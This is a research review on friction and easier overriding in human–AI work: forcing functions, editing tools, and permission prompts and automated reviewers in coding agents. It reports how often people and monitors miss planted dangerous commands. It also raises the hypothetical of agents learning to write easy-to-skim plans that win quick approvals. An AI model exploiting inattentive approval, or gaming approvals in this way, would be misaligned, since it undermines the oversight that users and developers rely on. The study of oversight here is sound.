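In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the doctor think, such as a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a requirement to rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI recommendations in an online experiment with 199 participants.

Participants saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something that had fewer but tasted similar, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons for them. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

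Three designs withheld the AI's suggestion at first. In one, participants had to click a button to see it. In another, they made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also included a note when the AI was unsure. Some participants did the task without any AI.

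When the AI was wrong, participants shown its suggestion from the start picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. The forcing designs lowered this to 48% and raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Participants without AI found it 49% of the time. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a bad suggestion.

The benefit also disappeared when Buçinca and colleagues averaged over all meals, including those where the AI was right. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without, and the quality of their final replacements did not differ significantly either. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, participants must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right, by about 5 points on a rough calculation. Forcing seems to have made them better at spotting the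 AI's mistakes but also more reluctant to follow it in general. The students who gave reasons did no worse when the AI's suggestions were sound.

None of the three designs made it harder to accept a suggestion once it appeared. Participants used the same lists whether they followed the AI or not, so the difference in effort between accepting and overriding stayed the same at the moment of choice. This is another reason to think that friction can work by making people think. But the three designs didn't differ significantly, so simply waiting worked about as well as having to decide first. Participants could see the meal while they waited, and some may have worked out their own answer.

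Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, raise a more basic objection to asking people to decide first, because the person and the AI still analyse the case separately. The person then has to make sense of the AI's answer while anchored to their own first guess. They prefer tools that question the person's reasoning or supply evidence for and against several options, without recommending one. Their paper is conceptual and has no data, but the objection could explain why people still accepted about half of the wrong suggestions in the meal experiment.

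Most later experiments have used text, plans and code instead of recommendations, so they extend the 2021 result but don't directly replicate it. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. They asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. The participants then judged, without AI, eight AI-generated passages about the same sources, half of which contained misreported evidence or conclusions that didn't follow from it.

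One group wrote the essay without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group began with a chatbot that guided them but wouldn't write text for them. They could switch to the ordinary chatbot once a language model judged that their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. The last group had the same two chatbots, but each member got access to the second after the same amount of time as a matched member of the third group, however little they had written.

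People who had to earn the chatbot spent longer on the essay, reported more effort and judged the passages faster than people who had the ordinary chatbot throughout. Total time did not differ significantly between the two groups. Compared with people who only had to wait, those who earned the chatbot judged the passages faster and sent it more messages. They were better at identifying the kind of error in a passage, but about equally good at noticing that there was one.

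These results somewhat support the view that thinking helps more than delay. They don't show that thinking helps people catch more errors, which matters most for selective acceptance. The comparison with waiting is weaker than the others because Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later, without random assignment. The friction came before the AI wrote anything, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a finished draft with a Send button.

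This kind of friction may do harm when people are in a hurry. Su and colleagues cite work by Zhi and colleagues (2026), who found that early access to a language model supported critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time. An office that wants staff to form a view before they see the AI's draft would have to give them time to do so.

### Questioning a plan

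An AI agent often shows a plan before it starts work, and the plan can be as hard to judge as a finished text. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short questions about the plan make people more careful. The 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Some had to answer questions about the plan before they could review the draft and decide whether to accept it.

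One group had to identify the plan's assumptions. For a summary of product reviews, one might be that every review is about the same version of the product. Another group had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group answered none.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing the mental effort that participants reported. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of question may be ineffective or even harmful. This makes more sense if the content of the question matters, because a question about assumptions directs people to a part of the plan where mistakes are likely. If friction worked mainly by making acceptance more laborious, two questions should help more than one, since they take more effort.

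The comparison also suggests how to improve written reasons. Tao and colleagues asked only for a justification, and many students answered with a phrase that would fit any suggestion. The researchers now recommend prompts that tell students what to evaluate and what evidence to look for. A question such as "does this source exist?" would have helped most of their students more than an empty box, but it works only if the designer can guess what kind of error to expect.

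### Extra clicks and slow typing

Other experiments add effort without requiring any reasoning. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 participants 60 multiple-choice questions on American foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could press a button to see a language model's answer. Some had to press a second button to confirm that they wanted to see it, but only on topics where they had beaten the model in a short quiz beforehand.

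The group with the second button looked at the model's answers less often, and its accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues find this encouraging, but it doesn't show that participants became more selective about when to use the model. The researchers didn't record what participants would have answered before seeing the model's choice, so we can't tell whether participants needed the help they skipped.

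The group also looked less often on biology questions, where nobody had to click twice, which effort alone does not easily explain. The message on the second button gave the number of questions out of ten that the model typically got right and the number that participants could expect to get right themselves. By design, it appeared only where the participant had done better. Participants in this group rated the model's accuracy lower on all four topics and tended to be more confident in their own answers, so the message may well have had more effect than the extra click.

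It's hard to say what an extra click does. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends an extra click or a disclaimer to slow users down at critical decisions and reduce their reliance on AI. Collins and colleagues provide some evidence that an extra click reduces reliance, but none that it makes people more selective. The disclaimer also looks weak. Every student in the written-reasons experiment saw a warning about AI mistakes, but nearly a third accepted everything when they didn't have to write reasons.

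A more drastic option is to make accepting an output as laborious as producing it. In one experiment, 38 software engineering students wrote Python programs for 25 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as people type. Half could accept a suggestion with one key as usual, while the other half had to type it out in full. The tool given to the second group also highlighted code they had pasted from the AI chat and showed AI comments beside the lines they had written themselves.

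The groups did not differ significantly in mental effort, confidence, frustration or progress. Students with the added friction started 4.3 tasks on average, compared with 5.3 for the others (p = 0.17), and about the same number in each group finished with a program that compiled (12 of 19 and 13 of 19). With so few students, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The null result provides little evidence about selective acceptance, because the experiment had no planted errors and didn't count how many bad suggestions people took. Students could also easily avoid the typing by copying whole blocks of code from the chat. One described taking the AI's code, trying it and working it out afterwards. Adding friction to one way of accepting outputs may just lead people to use another, and a designer who measured only the first would see acceptance fall even if it hadn't fallen overall.

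Most students didn't notice the highlighting and comments, or ignored them. Several said they felt short of time, although the experimenters had told them they didn't need to finish. Students did notice having to type out suggestions, which some found frustrating and others thought might make them consider the code more carefully. Typing out a suggestion forces a person to look at every character, but they can copy a line of code accurately without asking whether it's correct.

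### What users think of the friction

Buçinca and colleagues found mixed evidence that people like the most effective designs least, although they are often cited for that finding. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.72 for the forcing designs and 3.91 for the simple ones, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 and 3.78, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but not more mentally demanding.

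Consistent with the trade-off, participants who trusted the AI less and were less keen to use it tended to do better on the questions where it was wrong. This might mean that effective friction annoys people. Or people might have trusted the AI less because they caught it making mistakes, in which case their lower ratings would be a sign that the friction was working.

In the experiment with plans, participants also thought the less effective question was more helpful. They favored the one about changing a step, but the one about assumptions reduced overreliance more, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would have made the wrong choice.

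Some people seem to enjoy friction that others can't stand. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers an AI tool for generating ideas and deliberately made its output harder to use. After a task with normal output, the tool hid every second word in the next task, then showed the words slowly, one at a time, and finally described its ideas only through cryptic metaphors. The researchers wanted to stop designers from settling on the AI's first idea, since a brainstorm has no single correct answer.

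Some participants made good use of the friction by picking keywords out of the broken text, thinking of their own ideas during the delay and treating the metaphors as puzzles. One called the metaphors liberating. Two others rejected nearly all of the friction. One of them, who had copied the normal output word for word, found the friction "just annoying" because she wanted to get the ideas and move on.

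Kocaballi and colleagues infer that the people who most need friction may be the least willing to tolerate it. This is plausible, but it rests largely on one designer. Because everyone did the tasks in the same order, tiredness may partly explain why the second of the two designers gave up on the metaphors at the end. The tool also made the output itself worse, which is different from making a good output harder to accept.

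There is better evidence that friction helps some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of correct final choices from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more, a significant improvement. For the rest, the change from 3% to 6% was not significant. The difference between the groups shouldn't be exaggerated, because both got much better at the easier step of finding the right ingredient. Tao and colleagues have a similar worry about people who lack relevant knowledge. A student who has never read about theories of learning can't easily tell that one is invented, no matter how many reasons she has to write.

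### Stating reasons before an agent acts

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents need this kind of friction. People who supervise agents approve one request after another, stop paying attention and gradually lose the skills needed to notice a mistake. If developers then treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce confidently worded plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues call for several changes to how people approve an agent's work, most of which roughly resemble changes tested in the experiments.

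| Proposal | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Deciding first, in Buçinca and colleagues | Less overreliance across the three forcing designs, no overall gain in accuracy |
| Choose whether and when to see the AI's output | Asking for the suggestion, in Buçinca and colleagues | The same, with no significant difference between designs |
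| Answer a question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on | The assumptions question, in Ghosh and colleagues | Less overreliance, without more reported effort |
| Verify explicitly before the agent takes a consequential step, perhaps choosing between alternatives | None that is close | Unknown |

The third proposal has the best support, since Ghosh and colleagues tested almost the same question on AI plans, and the written reasons improved students' choices among suggestions. Neither experiment involved an agent already at work. Refusing an agent's action also stops the job, unlike rejecting a suggestion for a draft, so the difference in friction between refusing and accepting is larger, and a question that creates doubt may not be enough to overcome it.

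Repetition is a more serious difficulty. The students justified only eight decisions, in one class session. A programmer who had to approve 50 actions in an hour and took 22 seconds to explain each one would spend about 18 minutes writing explanations. Some students were already repeating a stock phrase by the end of their session, and a tired programmer might paste "looks fine" into every box.

Mitchell and colleagues seem aware of this. They would save the questions for high-stakes moments, limit what needs approval, and let people review related actions together as one set of changes. In the experiment with written reasons, students who decided item by item accepted everything almost as often as those with a batch choice, so that experiment gives little reason to insist on separate approvals, even if grouped review resembles the "accept all" button. Mitchell and colleagues also concede,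 citing Buçinca and colleagues, that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

The paper argues for a position and doesn't test its proposals. It does suggest occasionally planting known errors in the agent's output and recording whether the person catches them, to find out whether requiring a reason still works after the first week. An employer could compare the catch rate in the first month with the rate in the sixth, and do the same for a team that approves without giving reasons.

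## Designs that make editing and rejecting easier, and how they were tested

Designers can also narrow the time gap by making AI outputs easier to override rather than harder to accept. If the official in the benefits office could correct a payment in 60 seconds instead of 180, the gap would shrink from 178 seconds to 58. She would then gain from overriding whenever she thought the chance of an error was above 3.2%, down from 9.9%.

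She would have hardly any more reason to check, because the error rate at which a 30-second check becomes worthwhile would fall only from 2.3% to 2.2%. Easier editing therefore helps people act on doubts they already have, but it probably won't lead them to doubt many more outputs.

The main designs lower different parts of the cost of overriding:

| Design | How it works | Cost it mainly lowers |
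|---|---|---|
| Partial acceptance | The user keeps some proposed changes and drops the rest | Producing an alternative, since the good parts survive |
| Editing in place | The user types directly into the output | Operating the interface |
| Sentence-level choice | The user picks or writes an answer to one sentence at a time | Producing an alternative, and some checking, since the original sentence stays in view |
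| Several alternatives | The tool offers a few versions at once | Producing an alternative |
| One-click undo | The user reverses one change without losing the others | Operating the interface after accepting |
| Repairing one component | The user fixes the faulty part without regenerating the whole | Producing an alternative |
| Suggestions on request | The tool proposes nothing until the user asks | Dealing with unwanted output |
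| Editable plans | The user changes an agent's steps before it runs them | Undoing finished work |

### Editing effort in translation

Translation researchers were among the first to measure the effort of editing machine output, because translators were correcting it long before chatbots existed. Krings, in *Repairing Texts* (2001), divided the effort of post-editing (correcting a machine translation) into time, physical editing and thought. Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, found that professionals worked faster and produced better translations when they corrected a machine's draft than when they translated from scratch. They did not test the effect of making the same draft easier to edit.

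*Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (Lin, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) describes software that corrects people's translations, whereas people usually correct the machine's. It suggested small changes to German translations, such as adding a missing hyphen in a product description. Nine professional translators each reviewed 74 sentences of sportswear marketing, half of them with suggestions switched on. They had to accept or reject each suggestion with a tick or a cross, and could then edit the sentence freely. This is a form of partial acceptance, because a reviewer could take one correction and leave the rest of the sentence alone.

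Reviewers accepted 79% of the suggestions. Where the software had a suggestion, reviewers typed a median of about six characters per hundred when it was hidden and none when it was visible. The finished sentences were also better. A tenth translator ranked the nine versions of each sentence, and the median rank was first with suggestions and second without.

But the reviewers saved no time. At the median rates, a sentence of 100 characters took about 37 seconds with a suggestion and 36 without. One reviewer explained that they had to "read the entire sentence again anyway" because the software might have missed other errors. In Krings's terms, the suggestions reduced the physical editing but not the time, probably because the reviewers spent most of it reading and thinking.

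Rejecting a suggestion was slow even though the cross was as easy to press as the tick. A 100-character sentence took 33 seconds when the reviewer accepted the suggestion and 84 when they rejected it. Lin and colleagues think that wrong suggestions distracted people. Some of the sentences with rejected suggestions may also have been harder to begin with, so the 51-second difference isn't a clean measure of the extra effort of rejecting. It does suggest that making the two buttons equally easy to press removes little of that effort.

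### Suggestions that people ask for

A tool can also offer text only when the user asks for it. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing*, Alves Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek (2023) made an early comparison of this approach with automatic suggestions. Sixteen students wrote a complaint about old computers and a request for money for a university building. Half used Google Smart Compose, which shows a few words in grey as people type. The other half pressed one button to generate text with GPT-3, an early large language model, and another to insert it.

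Students accepted 35% of the unrequested suggestions in the first task and 41% in the second, compared with 54% and 63% of the requested ones. The comparison can't show that requesting suggestions raised the acceptance rate, because the two groups used different models, one of which offered a few words and the other several sentences. Students who asked for text were also presumably more likely to want it.

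The two rates also measure different choices. A writer can reject a grey suggestion just by continuing to type, but she must press Tab to accept it. Overriding therefore takes less effort than accepting, and the writer may never have read many of the "rejected" suggestions. Some students still disliked this design because deciding whether to press Tab interrupted their thinking. Suggestions that appear only when the writer asks for them remove that interruption and leave her own text as the default.

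### Replying sentence by sentence

Email is a better test of whether smaller units help, because a draft reply can be fluent and still get a fact wrong. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) built a phone app that lets people reply to an email while reading it. Tapping a sentence in the incoming email opens a box with six short suggestions, shown two at a time. They include accepting, declining and neutral answers, and users can also type their own. A second screen joins the answers together and has an optional button that polishes the whole email and marks its changes for the user to approve or discard.

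In a pilot with 17 people, 30% of emails consisted entirely of unedited suggestions. Zindulka and colleagues suspected that some participants had accepted whatever would finish the task fastest. In the main experiment, they therefore gave participants a short briefing with each email and withheld it from the AI. For example, participants might learn that they were unavailable on a certain date. Suggestions could then easily include commitments the user couldn't keep, which makes this one of the few editing studies with something close to planted errors.

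The 126 participants each answered three emails with the new design, three with a tool that drafted a full reply, and three without AI.

| Interface | Average time per email | Emails that missed a key fact |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.2 minutes | 13% |
| Full draft | 2.0 minutes | 18% |
| Sentence by sentence | 3.0 minutes | 23% |

People made the most mistakes with the sentence-level design, which gave them the finest control. The difference between it and each of the others was statistically significant, while the difference between full drafts and no AI was not. If the effort of editing were the main reason people let errors through, the sentence-level design should have led to fewer mistakes than full drafts.

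Participants took about a third of their sentence suggestions from the second or third page, so they were willing to look for a better answer. But they left 92% of the sentences they accepted unchanged. They also sent 78% of the full drafts without editing them by hand, although they had rejected 28% of the first drafts and asked for new ones. When a draft was wrong, telling the AI what to change was often easier than typing the correction on a phone.

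The full-draft tool may have done better because of its prompt box. People typed an instruction straight away for 82% of those emails, which let them give the AI facts it lacked. In the sentence-level design, suggestions appeared as soon as people tapped a sentence, which Zindulka and colleagues think may have encouraged people to accept them without much thought. In either design, full replies generated without any input from the participant missed a key fact 49% of the time. That figure comes from only 83 emails, and careless people may have been more likely to skip the input. Participants were also paid volunteers who weren't writing to real colleagues, so these error rates may be higher than in ordinary work.

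### Repairing one part instead of starting again

When users can only accept or discard an AI's proposal, they lose the good parts of a flawed one. In *OmniScribble*, Trinh, To and Le (2026) tested an alternative for turning sketches into animations. The AI first groups the lines of the sketch into objects, such as a bird and a branch, and then draws the path each object will follow. After each stage, the user can accept the proposal, repair it by hand or ask for a new one.

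Eight participants each made two animations with the AI and two by hand. They accepted 27 of the AI's 32 proposals immediately, including 15 of the 16 object groupings and 12 of the 16 sets of movement paths. Five participants intervened once each. Two repaired the proposal directly. The other three asked for a new version, but the first new version never fully fixed the problem, and they had to ask again or finish the repair themselves.

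Intervening still took much longer than accepting. The median time for the movement paths was 37 seconds when people accepted the first proposal, 93 when they changed it, and 158 when they drew the paths from scratch. These figures suggest that being able to repair or regenerate a proposal reduces the extra time needed to override it from about 158 seconds to 56, and therefore lowers the threshold for overriding by roughly two thirds. This estimate is rough at best, because the 93-second median comes from only four cases.

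In interviews, participants described choices that fit the cost model well. They fixed small errors by hand, partly because a new version might spoil the parts that were already right. They asked for a new version when a problem was easy to describe but tedious to fix by redrawing, such as movement in the wrong direction. They left minor errors alone when fixing them wasn't worth the effort.

Trinh and colleagues didn't plant errors, so the 84% acceptance rate could mean that the proposals were good or that people overlooked their faults. Only the participants judged the finished animations, rating how well they matched the intended motion. The study provides a useful estimate of how much work a repair takes but little evidence about whether people repaired the right things.

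### Trying several versions

When undoing a choice takes almost no effort, people can judge an alternative by trying it. In *Micro-Edits*, Tran, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets film editors do this. Editors often move a cut by a few frames so that the picture changes slightly before or after the sound. The tool marks promising places for the cut, such as where an actor's gesture would continue smoothly into the next shot. An editor can apply a suggestion, watch the result, reset it and try another.

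Sixteen editors tested versions of the tool, and Tran and colleagues had complete logs for nine. Each edited one short scene with the tool and another without it. The tool reduced the average number of editing operations from 51 to 19, and the rate from 4.9 to 1.4 a minute. Seven of the nine used the tool as intended, applying, previewing and resetting suggestions before settling on one.

The editors took longer on average with the tool, at 13.1 minutes per session compared with 11.4 without it. Tran and colleagues conclude that editors spent the effort they had saved on exploring more versions. That is plausible, but editors also spent an average of 3.6 minutes in the tool's gallery of reaction shots, which the ordinary software didn't have. One editor, whose session grew from 6 minutes to 17, accounts for most of the difference in the averages. Four of the nine editors were faster with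 the tool, including one who relied on its suggestions and performed only five operations.

Easy undo can therefore encourage exploration, but doesn't guarantee it. The results are also hard to apply to work where an output can be wrong. A film editor can watch two versions of a cut and see at once which she prefers, but a clerk who reads two fluent emails may not know which one offers a delivery slot that is still open. Showing the clerk several drafts would save her some writing but give her more text to check.

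### Approving each change

Long documents make overriding harder because an AI may change several places at once. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looked at lists of instructions and facts that guide an AI, such as a game's design rules or an assistant's memories of its user. A new item can contradict others further down the list. The tool highlights the likely conflicts, explains each one and proposes a change, which the user can accept, edit, replace or undo on the spot. The user must confirm each change before it counts as settled.

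Twelve participants added new information to two lists of 30 items. They used this tool for one list and, for the other, ChatGPT Canvas, an editor in which people can ask ChatGPT to rewrite a document. With the new tool, they individually triggered an average of 4 edits per task, compared with 0.65 in Canvas. They also took longer (5 minutes 41 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds) but reported no significant difference in workload.

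The workload result surprised Vaithilingam and colleagues, who suggest that greater control made up for the extra reviewing. In Canvas, rejecting a change could mean restoring an earlier version of the whole document, and participants had to do this eight times after drastic rewrites. One participant still found the confirmations "overkill" when there were few conflicts.

The extra edits are hard to credit to easier overriding alone. The new tool also made accepting slower by requiring a click for each change, and made errors easier to notice by highlighting them. Any of the three could have produced more edits. The study also didn't score the finished lists for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra edits improved them.

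One drawback of the highlighting was that five of the twelve participants skipped parts of the list that the tool hadn't flagged, although eight of the twelve said they wouldn't let an AI make changes without checking them. Participants were no more careful with Canvas. It failed to find any conflicts on 18 occasions, and on nine of those they accepted the result without looking further. An easy undo doesn't help with mistakes people haven't noticed, so the usefulness of a tool like this depends heavily on how few conflicts it misses.

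### Plans that people can edit before an agent acts

An editable plan lets people override an agent before there is anything to undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that asks for clarification if the task is unclear, then lists the steps of its plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask the agent to change them, and the agent starts only after the user accepts the plan. For example, if a company asked such an agent to rearrange a week of deliveries, the user could quickly delete a step that emails every customer, which might save days of correcting 200 emails afterwards.

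Changing one step in a plan can create more work, because later steps may no longer make sense. *Cocoa* (2024), a system that puts an agent inside a document editor, is designed to reduce this work. It offers several plans to choose from and lets the user assign each step to the agent or to herself. If an edit makes the plan incoherent, the system removes the later steps and writes new ones. This saves the user from rewriting those steps, but she still has to check the new ones.

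An editable plan makes overriding easier only if the error is visible in the plan, so even a careful edit can't catch every mistake. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants edited plans for everyday tasks such as itineraries and currency transactions, and an agent based on GPT-3.5 then turned the plans into a series of actions in a simulation. The researchers evaluated the quality of the plan and the accuracy of the actions separately. This distinction is useful because "transfer the money to the landlord" may be a good step, and the agent may still enter the wrong amount.

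The movement paths in the animation study are perhaps the closest available comparison because, like an agent's written steps, they were editable plans for what the software would do next. Participants changed a quarter of them. But a path drawn over a sketch shows fairly directly what will happen, while users have to imagine the result of a written step. People may therefore change fewer of an agent's written steps, even if the steps are just as easy to edit and just as likely to be wrong.

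### When easier editing raises acceptance

Making an output easier to change doesn't always lead people to depart from it more. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised test. For their paid predictions, participants chose between their own judgement and a statistical model they knew was imperfect. Some had to accept the model's predictions unchanged if they used it, while others could adjust each prediction by a limited amount.

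People were considerably more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions, and their own predictions were more accurate as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment mattered little. Even a limit of two percentile points made people more willing to use the model, though it was too small to correct a badly wrong prediction. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much.

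The *k* / *L* rule assumes that a person already has the AI's output and must decide whether to change it. Dietvorst and colleagues studied an earlier choice, whether to use the output at all. A clerk who refuses to use AI drafts that she can't edit may start using them once she can, then change one sentence and send the other four as they are. The company's records would then show both more editing and more AI-written text reaching customers.

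Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the tool is. The statistical model predicted better than most people did, so making it more appealing made their predictions more accurate. With a less reliable tool, the freedom to make small changes could lead people to rely on outputs they would otherwise have ignored. To find out whether an edit button helps, an employer would therefore have to count the errors in the finished work, including work by people who hadn't used the tool before it had the button.

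## Usage records and tests of approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer, and they may ask for permission dozens of times a day. The companies that sell these agents can count how often people accept and refuse the requests in their everyday work. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but like other usage logs, they don't show who read the request before clicking.

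### How one click can settle later decisions

When Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, it may show a permission prompt with the command `npm test`. Anthropic's documentation gives an example with four possible answers:

- Yes
- Yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions instead of the user
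- No

"Yes" and "No" settle a single action, while "Don't ask again" creates an allow-rule, an entry in a settings file that approves matching commands in advance. According to Anthropic, the rule for shell commands lasts permanently in that project, while permission to edit files ends with the session.

Users can also write allow-rules, and some are very broad. A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one it writes later. Users can also bypass the prompts completely.

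Other products have similar shortcuts. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a Codex approval prompt for replacing a word in one file. One of the options was to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any text file the agent can access.

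The four answers in the Claude Code example include a permanent yes but not a permanent no. To always refuse a command, a user has to set up a separate deny rule. The permanent yes becomes more attractive the more often a command recurs. If a programmer expects to run the tests another 100 times and takes three seconds to approve each run, "don't ask again" saves her five minutes. After she reads the command once, the agent can run it 100 times, even if the tests have changed.

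The user approves a plan before the agent starts work, and the approval covers the whole task. *Choose a permission mode*, a guide to Claude Code, lists three ways to approve a plan: start in auto mode, accept all file edits, or review each edit. The fourth option is to keep planning, which sends the user's feedback to the agent for another round. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar approval screen.

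Approval screens differ enough that an approval rate from one product may not apply to another. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several. ChatGPT Actions only lets users allow or deny an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets them edit the action before approving it, and the coding agent Devin lets them comment on its plans.

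### What the Claude Code records contain

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published later in 2026, in August, gives a rate of 97%.

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 97% |
| Plans rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
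| Users who had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts bypassed | 25% |

Many of the allow-rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of those with a rule, in which case about half did. Rules were becoming more common by about one percentage point a week.

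People also let agents act without step-by-step approval more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the difference as small. These users seem to have partly switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

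Anthropic's study attributed the change to growing trust. Impatience could equally explain it, since someone in her 750th session has already answered many prompts. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before then, which would leave a more trusting group.

The waivers make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it counts answers to prompts rather than actions. If the programmer allows `npm test` permanently, the records contain one approval and then nothing for the next 100 runs. People who bypass every prompt are also missing from the count, although they accept the most. The remaining prompts probably come from less routine commands and more careful users, and both should lower the approval rate. The rate nevertheless rose from 93% to 97%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have started proposing better commands.

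### Why people approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, while acknowledging that most commands are probably safe and routine. The rate alone can't show that approval is reflexive, because it also depends on how many prompts should be refused.

Figures from OpenAI suggest that very few of the actions that require approval are dangerous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Codex could take 9,280 of them freely, and the other 720 would have required a person's approval in manual mode. An automated reviewer approved 713 of those 720 and refused seven, or about 1%. This is only a rough guide, because the figures are an illustrative snapshot from a different product and the reviewer may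 have missed some dangerous actions.

An approval rate near 100% is weak evidence of carelessness. If ten of every 1,000 prompts should be refused, a programmer who refuses only those ten approves 99% of prompts, and one who never reads them approves 100%. Claude Code users refused about 30 in 1,000, so they probably also refused some safe commands that they considered pointless or badly chosen.

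Plans differ from commands because a user may have good reason to reject a plan that is safe, such as one that adds a login page using a library the company doesn't want. A bad plan can also waste hours of work, so plans are worth reading more carefully. They are usually written in ordinary language, whereas a command may be a dense line of code. Users also see far fewer plans than commands, so they have less opportunity to get tired of them.

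Disagreement also works differently in the two dialogues. Choosing "Keep planning" asks the agent to revise the plan, and the agent does most of the revising. A user might choose it to change one step in a plan they otherwise like, and the records would presumably count that as a rejection. Choosing "No" on a command prompt only refuses the action, although the user can press Tab to amend it. Based on interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

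Of these explanations, only the difference between the dialogues depends on the effort of overriding. More of the gap probably exists because most commands are harmless, and even a very careful user would have little reason to refuse 39% of them. To find out whether effort also matters, Anthropic could add a "try another way" button to the command prompts of a random half of users. If those users refused more of the risky commands but hardly any more of the harmless ones, the effort of refusing was part of the problem. The rejected plans at least show that users don't accept everything the agent proposes.

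### A test with one dangerous command

An experiment with planted errors gave Anthropic better evidence of inattention. According to Anthropic, a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

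Testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands (937 of 1,053), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that automated review missed, so asking these testers to check everything it allowed would have caught about one in twenty of those.

Repetition appears to have made testers less careful. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. But this decline explains only a small part of the overall approval rate, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. An agent that asked less often might reduce fatigue, but users might still approve most dangerous commands.

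Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, either. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who worked quickly and read little from the start.

The testers also had little reason to check, since they would have lost nothing if a practice project was damaged. Programmers may be more careful with their own files. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a tired programmer.

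Anthropic commissioned the test and had an interest in the result, since automated review lets its agent work longer without stopping. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. Someone who refused 14% of all prompts at random would, on average, have caught as many dangerous ones.

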